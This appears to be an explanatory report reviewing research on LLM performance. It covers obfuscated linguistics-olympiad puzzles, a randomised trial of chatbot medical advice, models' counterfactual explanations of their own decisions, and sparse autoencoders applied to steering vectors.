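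To test this, the researchers gave Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model, the puzzle text with either a dash between every two characters or each character as a separate token.

| Version | Standard tokens | Dashes | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.053 |
| Obfuscated | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.035 |

Neither change raised the scores, and Khouja and colleagues conclude that tokenisation alone does not explain the drop. The table supports this less strongly than they suggest. Obfuscation lowered the model's score by 0.037 with standard tokens but by only 0.006 with dashes. One would expect this if tokenisation were the main cause, though dashes may also make it harder for a model to recognise words it knows. The model also got more than nine in ten answers wrong under every condition, which makes any difference hard to measure.

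Choudhary and colleagues found that marking the boundaries between the meaningful parts of words improved the results of the stronger models they tested. They see this as a sign that models need better tokenisers for these languages. But the marks also make the puzzles easier, because finding the boundaries is part of solving them. In the invented puzzle, writing *tibe-ne* would show the solver where the plural ending starts.

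Unfamiliar spelling may also make a puzzle harder for people. Khouja and colleagues randomly assigned 172 English-speaking graduates to an original or an obfuscated version of one of six easy puzzles. Participants averaged 21.7 per cent on the originals and 16.0 per cent on the obfuscated versions. The difference was 5.8 points after adjusting for the puzzle assigned (p = 0.059), though people did slightly better on the obfuscated versions of two puzzles. Many participants scored no better than guessing. The researchers suggest that unfamiliar text made people try less hard, and participants with obfuscated puzzles did spend somewhat less time on them.

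The paper gives two different figures for LLMs on the same six puzzles. Its appendix reports a drop from 27.8 to 15.0 per cent, about twice the human drop. The main text, probably because it covers newer models, reports a drop from 45 to 37 per cent and adds that reasoning models lost only about as much as people did. Strangeness alone could therefore account for the reasoning models' whole drop on these puzzles. The researchers chose languages that Google Translate would not help with, so prior knowledge was of little use. A strangeness effect of that size could not explain a drop of 59 points on a Japanese puzzle.

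Research on game playing suggests that the way a problem is obfuscated also matters. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), renaming the terms in a game's formal rules only mildly reduced models' ability to work out what would happen over several moves. Random strings reduced it least and dictionary words most, probably because the words' usual meanings conflicted with the rules. An obfuscated puzzle could mislead a model in a similar way if the new spellings happened to resemble real words.

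A score on the obfuscated puzzle is therefore better evidence of reasoning than a score on the original, because obfuscation removes most of the benefit of knowing the language. The gap between the two scores is a poor measure of how much a model relied on that knowledge, since it also includes the effects of tokenisation and unfamiliarity.

### Newer methods and models

Scores also depend on how researchers run the models. In *Could language models win the International Linguistics Olympiad?*, Garnham and Shareghi used one obfuscated version of each LINGOLY-TOO puzzle and up to 32 attempts per question. Their method, LINGOLY-TEAM, has a model write out the rules of the language before applying them, then combines the answers from many attempts. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 23.4 to 36.5 per cent, DeepSeek R1's from 29.9 to 34.8 and Llama 3.3 70B's from 12.8 to 17.7. The models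 had no extra training, so a single attempt with a standard prompt had understated what they could do.

Models have improved much more than that since. LINGOLY-TOO's published results stop at GPT-5, from August 2025. The blogger yongzx tried the stronger GPT-5 Pro on that year's international puzzles without internet access, and it answered 8 of 98 questions correctly (*Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?*). *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the 2026 international puzzles before the puzzles were released, and members of the official jury marked the best solutions without knowing which model had written them. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, well above the gold-medal threshold of 70, and would have come fourth among the 255 contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver. The two years' results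 are not directly comparable, because the jury also gives marks for explaining the rules, but the improvement is far too large to be explained by marking alone. Newer models would probably also score well above 0.48 on LINGOLY-TOO.

Sánchez and colleagues did not obfuscate the spelling but checked for prior knowledge in other ways. When they removed language names and background information, seven models' scores fell slightly on average. The drop was statistically significant for only one of the five languages, Yélî Dnye, whose name contains a clue because *dnye* means "language". They also gave models multiple-choice questions about the five languages and their vocabulary. Kimi K2.6, an open model, got 83 per cent of these right and Claude Opus 4.8 got 69 per cent. On the puzzles, Claude's automatic score was 75 and Kimi's was 45, so greater knowledge of the languages does not explain Claude's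 lead.

The jury noticed that students tend to build one compact grammar that covers the whole puzzle, while models often worked question by question and sometimes contradicted themselves. In one puzzle, Gemini gave a wrong account of how Yélî Dnye forms some of its words, then switched to the correct one when a later question asked about colour terms directly. The test may have encouraged models to work this way, because it asked for a separate explanation with each answer.

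## Three cases where success in one setting did not carry over

In the puzzle benchmarks, a model works alone from a sheet that contains everything it needs. People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms rarely give it all the relevant information, and they then have to decide what to do with the answer. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, members of the lab and doctors tested whether models with extensive medical knowledge also help the people who consult them. Two earlier studies from the lab found similar gaps in work on explaining models. One tested whether a model can tell people what would change its decision. The other tested whether a tool for interpreting a model's internal states also works on vectors that researchers add to those states.

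### The medical advice trial

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 online participants selected to represent the UK's adult population. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* reports that participants had to respond to a scenario "as though they had encountered it at home".

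The researchers assigned people at random to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use any source. Most of the control group used a search engine, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. Participants named the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, such as treating themselves, seeing a GP or calling an ambulance. A panel of doctors had already decided which action was right. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026), a Reuters report, and heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* give these results:

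| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| People using other sources | 47% | About 43% |

Chatbot users were worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions, and Mahdi told Science News that this difference was statistically meaningful. Much of the coverage said that chatbots were "no better" than a web search, which is accurate only for choosing an action. According to Digital Health Insights, the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the control group's 47 per cent success rate equals odds of 0.89. Dividing by 1.76 gives odds of about 0.50 for chatbot users, or a success rate of about a third, which fits the table.

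The models were also less useful for deciding what to do, choosing the wrong action more than four times in ten even when given the full scenario. Danielle Bitterman of Mass General Brigham, who studies how patients use AI, suggested a reason in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. She suggested that models learn mainly from textbooks and case reports, and get much less experience of the open-ended decisions doctors make in practice.

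Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the study, concluded that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". The trial supports a narrower claim, because it compared chatbots with search engines and people's own judgement and had no group that saw a doctor.

### Where the conversations failed

The models named at least one correct condition in 65 to 73 per cent of their conversations with participants, according to heise. That was 22 to 30 percentage points below their success rate when given the full scenario. The success rate fell by at least another 30 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. By this rough estimate, at least half of the loss happened after the model had mentioned a correct condition.

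Poor prompting explains only the first of these losses, though some reports blamed it for the result. One participant told a model about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour but left out details of where they were and how often they came. The model suggested indigestion, but the scenario described gallstones. The second loss has more to do with the models' replies. Bean and colleagues found that models often mixed good and bad suggestions, and that users struggled to tell them apart.

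Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants with the haemorrhage scenario told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o advised going to hospital. The other called it "terrible", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room. The first description did give more medical information, since sudden onset is a well-known warning sign of this kind of bleed. But a stiff neck and sensitivity to light are worrying even without it, and a doctor would have asked the second person how the headache began.

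Exam scores would not have revealed these problems. The researchers compared the trial results with the models' scores on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. In 26 of 30 comparisons, models scored higher on the exam questions than people using those models scored in the trial, and exam scores above 80 per cent sometimes corresponded to user scores below 20 per cent. Exam questions have low ecological validity here because the relevant facts are already selected and nobody has to interpret the answer.

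### Old models and imagined symptoms

Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise that the figure for the models alone was "somewhat misleading", because people with expertise had probably written the queries. The 94.9 per cent is best read as what a model can do with a complete history written by a doctor. Schmid's objection does not affect the comparison between chatbot users and the control group, because both groups started from the same scenarios.

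The models were state of the art in late 2024, and OpenAI has since retired the version in the trial. An OpenAI spokesperson said its current models answer health questions much better and are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question, according to The Star. Mahdi thinks the models' medical knowledge was already so good that the problem lay in their interaction with people. His argument is strong for naming conditions, where the models had little room to improve, but weaker for choosing an action. It also does not settle whether a model that asks more questions would do better.

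Newer models seem to give better advice on how urgently someone needs care, although the evidence comes from tests without users. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models 60 cases from another study, and 81.8 per cent of the answers fell within the accepted range. This isn't directly comparable with the Oxford figure of 56.3 per cent, partly because 24 of the cases accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. The answer format can also greatly affect the advice. On one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care 25 times out of 25 when it answered in ordinary prose, but never when it had to choose a letter. GPT-5 still gave a mixture of right and wrong advice in 42 per cent of cases when researchers entered the same case several times, according to HealthCapital's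 *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*.

Ethan Goh of Stanford raised a different objection in The Star, that people may ask about an invented case differently than they would about their own health. This could bias the result in either direction. Real patients can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover, but participants had a tidier account of the symptoms than most patients could give.

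A much larger Google study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), partly addresses this. It randomly assigned 13,917 people with symptoms of their own to five versions of a chatbot in the Fitbit app. In the basic version, Gemini 2.0 Flash let the user lead the conversation. The other four drew out more information, either with the standard questions doctors learn or with questions the model chose. The researchers checked the chatbot's five most likely diagnoses against the one each participant reported getting from a clinician. On average, the four interviewing versions were 27.57 per cent more accurate than the basic one. Accuracy was 77.5 per cent with the standard questions and 72.1 per cent with the model's own, a difference that was not statistically significant.

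These results are good evidence that a chatbot can recover much of the information that users leave out, even without a newer model. They don't show that users would make better decisions, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what people concluded from it. In the Oxford trial, at least half of the loss came when people drew their own conclusions from the chatbot's answers.

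Bean thinks that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do, so that users don't have to write a perfect prompt. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, puts more weight on teaching the public to use these tools. The Google result favours Bean's approach, since the participants had no special training. People also seem willing to answer questions. Participants in the studies reported in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) valued a chatbot's requests for context even when this delayed the answer by several turns.

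What people leave out may depend partly on who they think will read it. DocCheck's *Vertrauen an der falschen Stelle* describes an experiment in which 500 people wrote reports of imagined symptoms. The reports were slightly less useful for judging urgency when people thought a chatbot, rather than a doctor, would read them.

Mahdi's team plans similar trials in other countries and languages. Huazhong University of Science and Technology has already completed one with 6,360 participants, comparing DeepSeek with a search engine, according to the registry entry *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. The trial measures people's own diagnoses and decisions about care, so it should test the Oxford result more directly than the Google study does.

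### Explaining a decision with a counterfactual

If a model rates a patient's risk of heart disease as high, a doctor might ask what would have to be different for the rating to be low. The reply is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a changed input that would have led to a different decision. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can explain their own decisions this way.

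Suppose that a model decides on loans using income alone, in steps of £1,000 from £10,000 to £110,000, and turns down someone who earns £24,000. Researchers ask it about every other income in separate conversations and find that it approves loans from £30,000 upwards. They then ask it what income would have changed its decision. Here are three possible replies:

| Reply | Model's decision at that income | Valid? | Excess distance |
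|---|---|---|---|
| £80,000 | Approve | Yes | 0.50 |
| £30,000 | Approve | Yes | 0 |
| £26,000 | Refuse | No | None, because the reply is invalid |

A counterfactual is valid if the model really does change its decision when it sees the new input in a fresh conversation. It is minimal if no smaller change would have been enough. The researchers measured how far a valid reply overshoots with

excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*),

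where x is the original input, x′ is the model's suggestion, x* is the nearest input that changes the decision, and d is the distance between two inputs. With only one feature, d is the difference divided by the full range. An income of £80,000 is therefore 0.56 from the original and £30,000 is 0.06 from it, which gives an excess of 0.50. The first reply is true but tells the applicant very little about the threshold. The third could lead them to apply again at £26,000 and get another refusal.

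The study used three tasks of this kind, each with two to four features: predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, and whether someone has heart disease. Each dataset contained every combination of the features' values, which came to between 1,600 and 1,936 cases. The researchers asked each model about every case so that they could find the smallest change that would alter each decision. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

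When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, the replies were usually valid but far from minimal. All of o3's replies were valid, but they overshot by an average of 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When asked what would make a house cost more than $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house in the dataset 46 per cent of the time. Across all models and tasks, 2.9 per cent of replies were exactly minimal.

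The researchers then asked the models for the smallest change that would work and explained how they would measure it. On the income task, the average share of valid replies fell from 97 to 36 per cent. The valid replies were now much closer to the boundary, but only 14.9 per cent of all replies gave the smallest possible change, and no model exceeded 32 per cent on any task.

Mayne and colleagues looked into several possible causes. A likely one is that models don't predict their own behaviour. In 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning, the model never tried to predict its own decision, and often referred to the boundary of some other model that it couldn't examine. Telling it to predict its own decisions raised validity only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent. The researchers point out that standard training doesn't reward a model for predicting how it would behave in another conversation.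 Two other explanations had less support. Unstable decisions were not the main cause, because when the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3, 91.4 per cent of its invalid counterfactuals failed under every wording. Weak arithmetic was not a general explanation either, because o3 identified the nearest of four options every time in a separate test.

The scoring counts near misses as invalid. In the loan example, a reply of £29,000 would be invalid, although the applicant would learn from it almost exactly where the threshold is. The researchers acknowledge that their measure of distance leaves out invalid replies, so it can't distinguish a near miss from a bad one. They expect models to do worse still on realistic problems with more features, which seems likely but is untested. The result also concerns only one kind of self-explanation. The researchers cite evidence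 that the reasoning that models write out before answering is useful for understanding their decisions, though there is disagreement in the field about how faithfully it reflects what happens inside the model.

### Reading steering vectors with sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also try to explain a model by examining its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) studied two tools for working with activations. Steering vectors change a model's behaviour, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help people interpret what the activations represent. Many researchers hoped that SAEs could also explain what steering vectors do, but earlier attempts had given mixed results.

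To make a steering vector, researchers take a multiple-choice question and add an answer that shows some behaviour, then do the same with an answer that doesn't. They subtract the second set of activations from the first and average the differences over many questions:

v = average of [a(question, answer with the behaviour) − a(question, answer without it)].

Adding the vector v to the model's activations makes the behaviour more likely. The study's main example was corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. One question was whether the model consented to being less helpful to people who don't pay.

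An SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, many of which seem to correspond to recognisable concepts. The one in this study had 16,384 features, of which 173 were active on average. Its encoder works out how strongly each feature is present with

f(a) = σ(Wa + b),

where W compares the activation a with each feature, b is a fixed adjustment, and σ keeps every value at zero or above.

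The first problem is that SAEs learn from ordinary activations, and steering vectors are much smaller, so the bias term b influences the result far more than the vector does. When the researchers gave the SAE a vector of zeros, most of the apparent explanation remained. Four of the five strongest features were the same as for the corrigibility vector, and the strongest, feature 4888, scored 89.06 for the zeros and 95.04 for the real vector.

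Making the vector larger does not solve this. Ordinary activations are strongly negative in the direction of feature 4888 whatever the text, and the SAE adds 86.20 to bring the total back to around zero. If both answers to a question contribute about −86, subtracting one from the other cancels that contribution, but the SAE still adds its 86.20, so the feature looks active. Multiplying the vector by ten would not restore the missing −86, because the subtraction left nothing in that direction to multiply.

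The second problem is that a steering vector can work partly by suppressing features, but an SAE cannot give a feature a negative score. Of the features that were active on the corrigibility prompts, 51.2 per cent were stronger for the answers without the behaviour. The SAE can give such a feature a score of zero, which makes it look irrelevant. It may also give a positive score to a different feature that points in nearly the opposite direction. For example, feature 14004 was strong on the answers without corrigibility, so the vector suppresses it. The SAE instead gave feature 3517 a positive score, as if the vector promoted it, although that feature was hardly active on either kind of answer.

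Both problems also appeared with six other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, though only in one small model, Gemma 2 2B. They arise when an SAE is applied directly to a steering vector, and are not evidence that SAEs fail on the ordinary activations they were trained on.

Other researchers had already proposed keeping the SAE's dictionary but finding the amounts of each feature differently. One method, gradient pursuit, searches for a small set of features that reproduces the vector, and another starts with the encoder's output and adjusts it. Mayne and colleagues considered these effective against the first problem, but thought they would still have to deal with negative amounts. They suggested running the SAE on the two ordinary activations first and subtracting the results afterwards. The SAE would then receive only the kind of input it was trained on, and the subtraction could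 produce negative amounts. However, each difference would contain the errors of two decompositions. They left testing this idea to later work, along with the harder question of whether the same vector might suppress one feature in one context and promote its opposite in another. If it does, no single list of features would explain the vector in every context.
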